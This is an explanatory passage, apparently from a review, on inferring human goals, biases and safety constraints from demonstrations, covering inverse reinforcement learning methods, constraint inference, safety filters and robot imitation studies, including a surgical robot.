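For example, suppose a walker values a reward $r$ that is $d$ minutes away at $r/(1+d)$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. A bakery with reward 6 is five minutes away, and a café with reward 10 is two minutes past it. At the start, the walker values the bakery at 1.0 and the café at 1.25, so they head for the café. At the bakery door, they value the bakery at 6 and the café at only 3.3, so they go in. If this happens every day, a learner that assumes all errors are random will become increasingly confident that the walker likes the bakery best. A learner that allows for hyperbolic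 discounting can also consider that the walker prefers the café but gives in to temptation. If the walker starts taking a longer street that avoids the bakery, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

Evans and colleagues showed the same kinds of choices to people, who also explained some of them by systematic errors and took those errors into account when judging preferences. This supports the idea that ordinary knowledge supplies some of the missing assumptions. But the model itself assumes that the café's value of 10 represents what the walker really wants and that the change of mind at the door is an error. Someone who thinks people should enjoy the moment could conclude from the same walks that the change of mind shows what the walker really wants.

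This approach requires researchers to list the possible biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) tries to learn the planner from data instead. It trains a neural network, which takes a reward function and produces a policy, to act like simulated demonstrators with systematic biases. Because of the planner–reward problem, the method needs either some tasks where the learner already knows the reward function or the assumption that the demonstrator is close to rational. In the second case, the network starts as a nearly rational planner and then adapts to the demonstrations.

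The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the goal than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated a planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need some middle ground between learning from data and building in known human biases.

### Drivers who do not notice everything

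Drivers also make mistakes because they overlook things. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual problem by assuming the driver's goal is known and inferring what the driver pays attention to. In their model, a driver picks a few objects to attend to and plans as if nothing else were there. The driver picks them by weighing how useful each object is for planning against the effort of attending to it, with a personal bias towards or away from certain kinds of object.

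The first test used 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver had different biases and made 125 trips across 25 layouts. The method estimated the biases about ice and cones well. Biases about parked cars were harder to estimate, because a driver who hit one lost 100 points and the trip ended. Drivers therefore paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely affected their driving.

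They then tested whether ordinary IRL could explain an inattentive driver's behavior by inferring an unusual goal. The learner was given 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. It knew the real rewards and could adjust the discount factor, the amount of randomness, and an added bonus for driving on ice. The driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly crossed the first, avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. In this layout, no goal the learner could express reproduced the effect of not seeing the ice.

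In a larger test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes from recordings of real roads. Each driver attended to one other vehicle at a time, and the researchers recovered the drivers' biases from 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The other vehicles followed recorded human movements, but the simulated drivers' behavior matched the model's assumptions exactly. The simulated drivers also could not shift their attention during a trip, as real drivers do. Because the learner was given the goal, the experiments don't show that it could infer goals and attention together.

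### Experts who are still learning

A new driver's mistakes may disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically what an observer can infer from someone who is still improving, and compares two kinds of improvement.

In one setting, the only assumption is that the expert's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find nearly optimal actions by repeating the expert's latest choice in each situation. It can't learn much else, because the expert may always make the best choice, and that doesn't reveal how much better the choice is than the alternatives.

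In the other, the person is still noisily rational, but their estimates of each action's value gradually become correct. The observer can then infer all the values from how often the person takes each action, as it could with a noisily rational driver who already knew them. Early choices distort the count, but their share shrinks as the recording gets longer. If the person's own errors fade quickly enough, a recording 100 times as long reduces the observer's average error to roughly a tenth. The bound on this error is weak when the person rarely takes some of the actions.

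These proofs assume that the observer knows $\beta$ and that the person's estimates eventually become correct. They don't cover a habit like the Saturday turn if the driver never unlearns it. The paper reports no experiments.

### Robots that ask

A demonstrator may also do most of a task carefully but neglect one part. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at various distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy to control it.

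Merker and colleagues give each feature $i$ of the task its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is its total for the feature, and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it. If the laptop has no effect on the movements, either $\theta_i$ or $\beta_i$ could be zero. This is a small version of the planner–reward problem, and the robot deals with it by asking:

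1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to that feature, and find the features the person probably neglected.
3. Name them to the person, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and ask for new demonstrations.
4. Estimate the goal from all the demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

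When some features might be irrelevant, a language model first removes those a typical person wouldn't care about, so the robot gets some of its normative assumptions from the language model.

In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then received up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified generally led to better estimates of the goal than asking about random ones.

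Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, showed its current attempt, or named the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues scored the movements the robot would choose under each goal it learned, on a scale whose lowest and highest possible scores were 1 apart. The average score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its attempt.

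Most of this small gain came from step 4. When the robot weighted everything equally in the demonstrations that followed a named feature, the score fell by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Unless the feature is named, though, a robot has no basis for the weighting, because it doesn't know what the person is concentrating on. People who had watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature was the problem. Naming the feature did not reduce their reported workload, and only five of the twelve participants preferred that method.

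The experimenters had told all participants that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether a question can draw attention to something a person has neglected, but not whether the robot can recognise a person who really doesn't care about the laptop.

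## Simulation studies of the safety limits and trade-offs experts keep

The half-minute recording left open whether our driver was trading the cyclist's room against time or keeping to a limit of 1.5 metres. A third possibility is a priority order, in which the driver compares options on the most important aim and considers the next aim only to break ties. Suppose the driver has three ways of getting past:

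| Option | Clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past now | 1.2 m | 0 s |
| Wait for a gap in the traffic | 1.6 m | 12 s |
| Wait until the road widens | 2.5 m | 60 s |

A trade-off adds points for each metre of clearance and subtracts points for each second of delay. If a metre adds 40 points and a second subtracts 1, squeezing past scores 48, waiting for the gap scores 52 and waiting the full minute scores 40, so the driver waits for the gap. On the way to hospital, a second might subtract 4 points. The scores are then 48, 16 and −140, and the driver squeezes past. Under a constraint of at least 1.5 metres, the driver waits for the gap in both cases, because squeezing past leaves too little room and clearance beyond 1.5 metres adds no benefit. A driver who puts clearance first in a priority order waits the full minute in both cases, because even an extra centimetre outweighs any delay.

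The forms also differ when every option is bad. If the cyclist swerves and the driver can leave only 0.5 or 0.9 metres, neither gap satisfies a 1.5-metre constraint, but a priority order still selects 0.9. A constraint can be seen as a priority order with two levels, where the top level records only whether the expert kept the limit. The same three forms can also describe how a surgeon balances speed against blood loss, or how a language model answers when honesty and kindness conflict. The simulation studies below infer constraints, and one also infers trade-offs. None infers a priority order with more than two levels.

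### What one detour reveals

A walker can take 6 steps through a patch of grass or 10 steps round it, and each step costs 1. A noisily rational walker with $\beta = 1$ and no reason to avoid the patch goes round with probability

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-6} + e^{-10}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4}} \approx 0.018.$$

If the patch is forbidden, the walker always goes round it. A detour is therefore about 56 times as likely with the constraint as without it. A learner that gave the constraint a 1% chance beforehand would raise that to 36% after one detour and 97% after two.

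But this compares a ban only with having no reason to avoid the grass. If crossing it instead carries a penalty worth 8 steps, the direct route counts as 14 steps and the walker goes round 98.2% of the time. Each detour is then only 1.02 times as likely under the ban as under the penalty, so the learner would need about 127 detours in a row to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the ban. If the walker is perfectly rational, any penalty above 4 steps produces the same detour as an absolute ban, and the learner can't distinguish them however many detours it sees.

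A much longer detour would distinguish the two walkers. If a flood lengthens the way round to 20 steps, the walker with the 8-step penalty crosses the grass, while the walker with the ban still goes round. But a walker who goes round could also have a penalty of 15 or 100 steps instead of a ban. Each detour a rational expert accepts sets a minimum for the penalty, but none can show that the penalty is infinite.

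Emergencies are the natural test of whether an expert is keeping a strict limit or making a trade-off. If someone is hurt and every step counts ten times as much, the penalty for the detour rises from 4 points to 40. But emergencies are rare, and people seldom record demonstrations during them. Some apparent limits are clearly trade-offs, since drivers sometimes break traffic rules.

The calculation also assumes that the learner knows what the walker wants apart from the constraint. A walker who enjoys the longer path would take it without a ban or a penalty. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior the reward does not.

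### Adding constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They started from Ziebart and colleagues' model of whole paths and removed the forbidden ones. For a path $\zeta$ that obeys the set of constraints $C$,

$$P(\zeta \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\zeta)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the path's total reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of the numerator over all permitted paths. Any other path has probability zero.

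Forbidding something the expert never did leaves the numerator alone and makes $Z$ smaller, so every demonstration becomes more probable. If a share $q$ of the paths expected without the constraint would have broken it, each demonstration becomes $1/(1-q)$ times as probable. For the grass, $q$ is 0.982, which gives the factor of 56 again. The algorithm looks for constraints with a large $q$:

1. Build a model of the surroundings with a known reward and no constraints.
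2. For every state, action and feature, calculate the share of expected paths that would include it at least once.
3. Cross out everything that appears in a demonstration. Of the rest, pick the candidate with the largest share.
4. Check how much closer the expected paths come to the demonstrated ones if this candidate is forbidden. If the improvement is below a threshold, stop without adding it. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

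Choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry proved that the chosen constraints rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. The search needs a threshold, because without one it would forbid everything that the demonstrations do not contain.

In one test, the algorithm received 100 simulated demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid. It found forbidden squares, a forbidden action and a forbidden type of terrain, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm inferred many false constraints, even though the constraints closely matched the recorded paths.

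In a second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm learned its reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It then correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the blocked squares and marked three free ones as forbidden.

This method can find a limit only if every demonstration obeys it. If our driver passes a thousand cyclists with at least 1.5 metres to spare and one with 1.4, the learner can no longer infer a limit of 1.5. Ordinary reward learning can tolerate the exception, but it never learns an outright ban.

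### Learning a constraint with a neural network

Checking every state one by one is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a neural network to score each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Their method, ICRL, is a loop:

1. Train a policy to collect as much of the known reward as it can while almost never doing what the network forbids.
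2. Compare the policy's trajectories with the expert's.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of what the expert did and lower the scores of what the policy did.
4. Return to step 1 with the new scores.

In the first round, the policy takes the route with the highest reward. If the expert never uses that route, the network lowers the route's score, and the policy has to find another. An extra term in the training objective pulls all scores towards 1 so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

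The underlying mathematics also covers softer limits. Each action has a violation score, and the expert keeps the expected total within a set maximum. A maximum of zero is an absolute ban, while a higher one would let our driver occasionally come within 1.5 metres. Anwar and colleagues tried to recover only absolute bans.

In one test of ICRL, a simulated vehicle was supposed to drive laps of a track and earned 3 points each time it entered certain squares. A policy trained on the points alone shuttled back and forth on one square, while ICRL learned from the expert's laps to drive around the track. In two other tests, simulated walking robots earned reward for distance but were not allowed behind a certain line. ICRL matched the expert in these tests, and so did a comparison method adapted from ordinary imitation learning.

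The two methods produced different results when Anwar and colleagues applied the learned constraints to different robots, one of which had two disabled legs. The new robots performed as well as an expert with ICRL's constraints, but with the other method's constraints they stayed within the limit and earned less reward than robots that ignored it. The other method's constraints were apparently far too restrictive, which had not mattered while the robot and the task stayed the same.

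### Limits that people kept in simulated tasks

Most of these experiments use programs as experts. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) instead recorded a person steering simulated robots from a keyboard, with 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They gave the learners the reward for the task but did not specify which areas or contacts were unsafe.

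SafeQIL estimates how likely each state is to come from the demonstrations, without trying to identify the safety limit itself. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task's reward with a penalty and discourages the learner from valuing any action more highly than the demonstrator's action in the most similar recorded state. This makes actions that lead back to familiar states more attractive to the learner.

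The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the task reward in brackets. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced VICRL, which uses a probability distribution over possible constraints.

| Task | Person | Learner that ignores limits | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) |
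| Circle within a boundary | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) |
| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) |

The person's cost was always zero, and only VICRL came close to that, on the boundary task, where the limit was simplest. SafeQIL had a lower cost than both versions of ICRL on every task, but it earned less than half the person's reward when moving among obstacles, and its reward was negative on the last two tasks. Results also varied widely across the three training runs. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was larger than its mean.

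More demonstrations usually made the results worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, and nearly every method lost safety, reward or both. They suspect that the person's strategy drifted over several days of recording, so the demonstrations showed conflicting actions in similar situations, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a learner should sometimes treat even one expert's demonstrations as if they came from several people.

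### Experts who want different things

Disagreement between experts can also help reveal the limits they share. If a walker who likes grass never steps in the water, this may be because the water has no grass. If a walker who likes rocks takes a different route and also avoids the water, a shared limit becomes more likely.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, built a method called MOCI around this idea. It assumes that every expert keeps the same limits but has their own trade-offs, and it doesn't know which expert produced which trajectory. It repeats three steps:

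1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type of expert.
2. Revise each type's weights, relying most on the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Among the squares that nobody visited, forbid those whose removal makes the whole set of trajectories sufficiently more probable.

The demonstrations were 20 unlabelled trajectories on a grid of 25 squares, ten from a simulated walker who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Both had to avoid water. MOCI correctly inferred each walker's preference. Its mean squared error in identifying the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's approach and 0.36 for ICRL. If each square is counted as either right or wrong, these figures correspond to about one, six and nine wrong squares.

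Separating the two walkers explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI as if all the trajectories came from one type of expert, the error over 50 repetitions was still only 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. MOCI also requires the number of types in advance, and it finds only absolute bans.

MOCI would incorrectly model a group whose members keep different limits. If one driver refuses to use motorways and another uses them daily, avoiding motorways cannot be a shared constraint, so MOCI has to treat the first driver's refusal as a strong dislike. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe an earlier method, Multi-Modal ICRL, that allows each group of experts its own constraints.

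### Learning limits without unsafe examples

Several methods need examples of unsafe behaviour for comparison, either from a learner that tries things out or from existing recordings. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the comparisons inside a learned model. If an expert always does the best thing permitted, any alternative that would have paid better must break a limit somewhere. Their method, CF-KKT, uses this as follows:

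1. Learn from the expert's recordings how actions change the state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 recorded steps, alter the actions at random, and predict what would have happened.
3. Keep the altered versions that would have earned more than the expert, counting an estimate of what they could still earn afterwards.
4. Train a network to mark these versions as forbidden and the expert's own states as allowed.

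The training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best solution to a problem with limits. Roughly, if a small change in the expert's action would have increased the reward, some limit must have prevented that change. For example, a driver who is late but stays at exactly 50 km/h on an empty road is probably obeying a speed limit.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the inferred forbidden area overlapped the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707. ICSDICE, the main comparison method, averaged 0.425 even though it also had recordings that could include violations. Routes planned with CF-KKT's maps were in forbidden areas 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE.

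They then tested CF-KKT on five simulated walking and running robots, with 50 expert trajectories for each. The robots broke their limits 34.6% to 96.8% less often with CF-KKT than with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, and the smallest was from 83.0 to 54.3. CF-KKT inferred the limits from safe recordings alone. But to train the robots' final policies, the researchers also used 200,000 recorded steps from policies that might have broken the limits, leaving out the steps that CF-KKT marked as unsafe.

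A single trajectory can be enough if the learner already knows the form of the limit and is missing only one number. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used the KKT conditions to estimate that number for four robots. For one robot that had to stay above position −3, they estimated the limit as −2.98. For another with the same limit, they estimated −2.05, and they suspect its demonstrations were further from optimal.

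Both parts of the approach depend on knowing the reward. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a neural network's approximation, one robot's violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 steps in 1,000. The assumption that the expert always takes the best permitted action is just as important. When our driver mistakenly turns left on Saturdays, a learner that relies on this assumption will conclude that turning right, which would have earned a higher reward, is forbidden.

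### Safety filters

A learned limit can also be used to correct another controller's actions rather than to train a new policy. A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and, if the action would lead to danger, changes it as little as possible. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) learned such filters from demonstrations.

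Their filter relies on a function $B$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It permits only actions for which

$$\dot B + \alpha B \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is how fast $B$ is changing and $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from danger, $B$ may fall quickly. At the edge, where $B$ is zero, it may not fall at all. To learn $B$, they used a loop like ICRL's to infer a constraint, labelled simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe with it, and trained $B$ on the labels.

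They compared this with a filter trained on the true labels. They used 150 demonstrations for the point robot, 100 for the car and 60 for the quadrotor, a small drone.

| System | Collisions, inferred limit | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, inferred limit | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
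| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The quadrotor was much less safe when the limit was inferred than when it was known. A slower form of training reduced its collision rate to 9.3%. Two older ways of learning filters from demonstrations had collision rates of about 66% and 75% on this task.

A good safety filter has to act before the system reaches the limit. A car travelling at 50 km/h five metres behind a cyclist has not hit anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Yang and Sibai cite a proof that an ideal constraint learner, given suitable demonstrations, also marks such states as forbidden. This is useful for the car that provided the demonstrations, but a heavier van needs more room to stop, so the car's filter permits some states from which the van cannot stop in time.

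### Whether real limits look like this

Because the researchers chose the limit in each simulation, they could count wrongly forbidden squares, measure how much the inferred and true forbidden areas overlapped, and discover that a method had avoided violations only by banning too much. Several methods made serious errors even when the true limit had exactly the form they were designed to find.

Simulation can't establish whether real experts' limits have that form. The limits in these studies were obstacles, lines, maximum speeds and joint angles, all sharp and unchanging. Most of the experts were programs that maximised a known reward within those limits, as the learner assumed. Our driver's 1.5 metres may increase with speed and be larger for a child than for a confident adult. It may be a habit, or the driver may go closer when there is enough to gain. A method that looks for a fixed boundary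 will infer one in all these cases. The 16 volunteers and the person at the keyboard were real people, but they kept to limits the researchers had set.

### Forbidden or merely useless

A place that no demonstration enters may be off limits, or the expert may have had no reason to go there. MOCI marked ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had visited them. Yang and Sibai's point robot learned to treat the open space far from the obstacle as unsafe because all the demonstrations passed close to the obstacle.

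The likelihood calculation itself doesn't support such conclusions. Suppose only one walker in a thousand would cross a distant patch of grass if it were allowed. Each walk that avoids the patch favours a ban by 1.001 to 1, so it would take about 2,300 such walks to reach odds of 10 to 1. The learner's estimate of whether the patch is forbidden should stay close to where it started. The error comes from having to label every place as forbidden or allowed, when the demonstrations contain almost no evidence about many of them.

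Which label does less harm depends on the situation. Our driver's recordings never show the car on the grass verge, because there is no reason to use it in ordinary traffic. Treating the verge as forbidden does no harm until an ambulance comes up behind and needs the lane. A car that treats it as allowed can make way, but it might also use the verge to overtake the cyclist on the inside.

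## Robot experiments with one to two hundred demonstrations

A success rate on a real robot depends on both working out what to do and being able to do it. A robot arm can choose the right action and still drop the ball, whereas in most of the simulated grids and mazes, a learner that chose the right move also completed it.

### Copying one task

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how the success of four copying policies depends on the number of demonstrations. A small robot arm, which costs a few hundred dollars in parts, had 30 seconds to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot arm followed. Cowling trained each policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations and compared the policies on the same ten arrangements of the balls. Each larger training set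 included all the smaller ones. The study had 1,340 scored trials.

Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had no earlier training on robots. ACT predicts the next 100 actions at once, and Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. The other two, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Both had already trained on recordings from other robots, $\pi_{0.5}$ on far more of them. The table gives successes out of trials:

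| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

With 12 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ did about as well as ACT with 50, so its earlier training replaced several dozen demonstrations of this task. From 100 demonstrations on, that training gave no measurable advantage, and ACT was slightly ahead by a margin that could be due to chance.

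Camera and joint data from each trial showed how the policies failed. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100 or 200, it reached the ball in 119 of 120 trials and nearly always delivered it. From 25 demonstrations on, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the ball in at least 37 of every 40 trials but carried it in only 28 to 31, so most of its remaining failures were in holding the ball.

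More demonstrations might have fixed that with longer training. Cowling trained every policy for the same number of steps, so each frame was used about one-seventeenth as often with 200 demonstrations as with 12. $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained on each frame of the largest set only about twice. Its flat results could reflect a real limit on performance or too little training.

Small differences in the table also mean little. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements, the totals differed by two successes on average, and the outcome changed on a third of the arrangements. With ten trials each, two policies must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

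Some policies copied a part of the recordings unrelated to the task. The operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and Diffusion Policy learned to wait too. After training on the original recordings, it never started moving in 106 of 110 trials. Cowling then cut the opening pause from the same recordings and retrained the policy, which failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials. The table shows the retrained policy's results. The camera image doesn't change while the arm is still, so a policy that has learned to stay still when it sees that image can do so until time runs out.

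When trained only on the original recordings, SmolVLA never started in 94 of 200 trials. ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ were trained on the same recordings and always started. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds of movement at a time, which is longer than the typical pause and may have helped it get past the pause. But $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts only about half as far ahead, so prediction length cannot be the whole explanation.

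For $\pi_{0.5}$, the training method mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Cowling got the results in the table by retraining the whole part of the network that produces movements. A method that adjusts only 0.07% of the network's weights succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. A single trial run with a higher learning rate did much better, so this method may only need different settings. A researcher who had tried it only with the standard settings could easily have concluded that 200 demonstrations were not enough for this task.

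### Clipping and cutting in gallbladder surgery

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot, also called SRT-H, on about 90 times as many recordings as Cowling's largest set contained. The robot learned one phase of gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon closes two tubes with metal clips and cuts them. These are usually the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. The phase has 17 steps, so a robot that completed each step 95% of the time and could not recover from errors would complete the phase only 42% of the time.

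*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which contains more than 18,000 demonstrations, or roughly 1,000 per step. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded about 20 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. To get many recordings from each gallbladder, the assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, making the real cut only on the last repetition. For the other repetitions, the researchers edited the motion data so that the scissors closed fully.

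The assistants also recorded themselves deliberately putting the instruments in bad positions, such as beside the tissue to be grasped, and then correcting them. These recordings serve the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted camera images for ALVINN.

SRT-H uses two networks. Every three seconds, the upper one takes the five most recent camera frames and outputs the next step, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a correction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower network receives the correction if the judgement is yes and the next step if it is no, then produces about two seconds of movement. Because the instructions passed between the networks are in ordinary language, a person can also step in with a spoken correction.

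*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary, reports that the upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction is often harmless if the instrument is still clear of the tissue, because the network runs again three seconds later.

The robot completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. People reloaded the clips and changed the tools, but nobody intervened in the movements. In one trial, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once and a correction redirected it to one. SRT-H took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, though its movements were shorter and smoother. Eight successes in a row are encouraging but leave the failure rate uncertain, since a robot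 that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of the same result.

Kim and colleagues also tested versions of the system without corrective instructions, without the cameras on the instruments, without the two-level structure, and without DAgger-style training for the upper network. They found that the two-level structure made the robot better at recovering from bad positions.

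Tissue outside the body does not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. SRT-H coped with red dye in place of blood, which it had never seen in training, but dye does not keep flowing from a cut. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a different system, which learned to remove an appendix by keyhole surgery without any demonstrations from a robot and then operated in a living body.

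### Writing the intent as a program

Someone who puts a spatula and then a brush upright in a pot may be following a rule about size, starting with whatever is nearest, or just clearing the table. Copying the movement is consistent with all three explanations, and it will fail if the pot is somewhere else.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, describe each possible intent as a short Python program. The program takes a list of the objects in a scene and produces instructions for a planner: what to achieve, in what order, and which conditions to keep throughout. "Put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" therefore becomes a different set of instructions in a kitchen with five utensils. The method works from one to three demonstrations:

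1. Reconstruct from camera images which objects were there, where they were and how they moved.
2. Ask a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to propose several programs that might describe the intent.
3. Reject any program whose instructions the demonstration breaks. For each of the others, have the planner find different ways of carrying out the same instructions.
4. Score each program by how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would be, compared with those alternatives, if the program were the true intent.
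5. Show the model the scores and the reasons for them, and ask for better programs. Repeat from step 3 for a set number of rounds.
6. Run the best program on a new scene and plan new movements for it.

Step 4 is an approximate form of Bayesian inference. It applies the noisily rational model twice, once to the demonstrator's choice of strategy and once to the exact movement. A strategy here is a sequence of operations, such as moving a coaster closer before putting a mug on it. The probability of choosing a strategy is

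$$P(\text{strategy}) \propto e^{-\beta F}, \qquad F = -\frac{1}{\beta'} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta' C}\, \mathbf{1}\big].$$

The average is over many movements that the planner tries for that strategy. $C$ is the cost of a movement, $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the movement works and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ are the rationality parameters for strategies and movements.

This formula favours strategies that are hard to get wrong. With both parameters set to 1, a strategy with a cost of 1 that works in one try out of 100 has an $F$ of 5.6, while a strategy with a cost of 3 that always works has an $F$ of 3. Under the model, the demonstrator chooses the second 93% of the time, even though the first has a lower cost when it succeeds.

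The score is also higher for programs that explain details of the demonstration. If someone carries a mug upright to a coaster, the movement fits both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright". Suppose only 5% of the planner's low-cost movements for the first instruction keep the mug upright. The demonstration is then 20 times as likely under the second. Detours counted as evidence of a forbidden patch of grass for the same reason. However, the 5% describes the planner's movements, and most people carry a mug upright even when it is empty, so the method could mistake a habit for a requirement.

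Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated two-dimensional world with 35 kinds of task. In one, the rule was to put the largest triangle in the top right corner and the other triangles in the bottom left. On the 25 tasks that were mainly about position and order, the method succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, the same vision-language model succeeded 19% and 22% of the time, so extra demonstrations helped much more when the planner checked the model's proposals against them. On ten harder tasks, with conditions or counting, the method succeeded 24% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 14% for the model without the planner's scores.

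People also found these tasks difficult. Participants who watched videos of the demonstrations and described the rule in words were often wrong, and the method did better with three demonstrations than the participants did with one.

The second test used a real robot arm on four sorting and tidying tasks, with demonstrations two to four minutes long. With one demonstration, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of a vision-language model planning without this kind of inference. With three demonstrations, it was 28 points higher.

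Zandonati and colleagues judged success by the robot's plans, not by whether it finished the task. They reconstructed new scenes from camera images, planned the robot's behaviour in them, and counted a success if the plan would have achieved the demonstrator's intent with nothing slipping or falling. By this measure, the method succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. They describe the physical runs but give no success rate for them. The arm often missed or dropped objects, partly because it carried out its whole plan without checking its progress.

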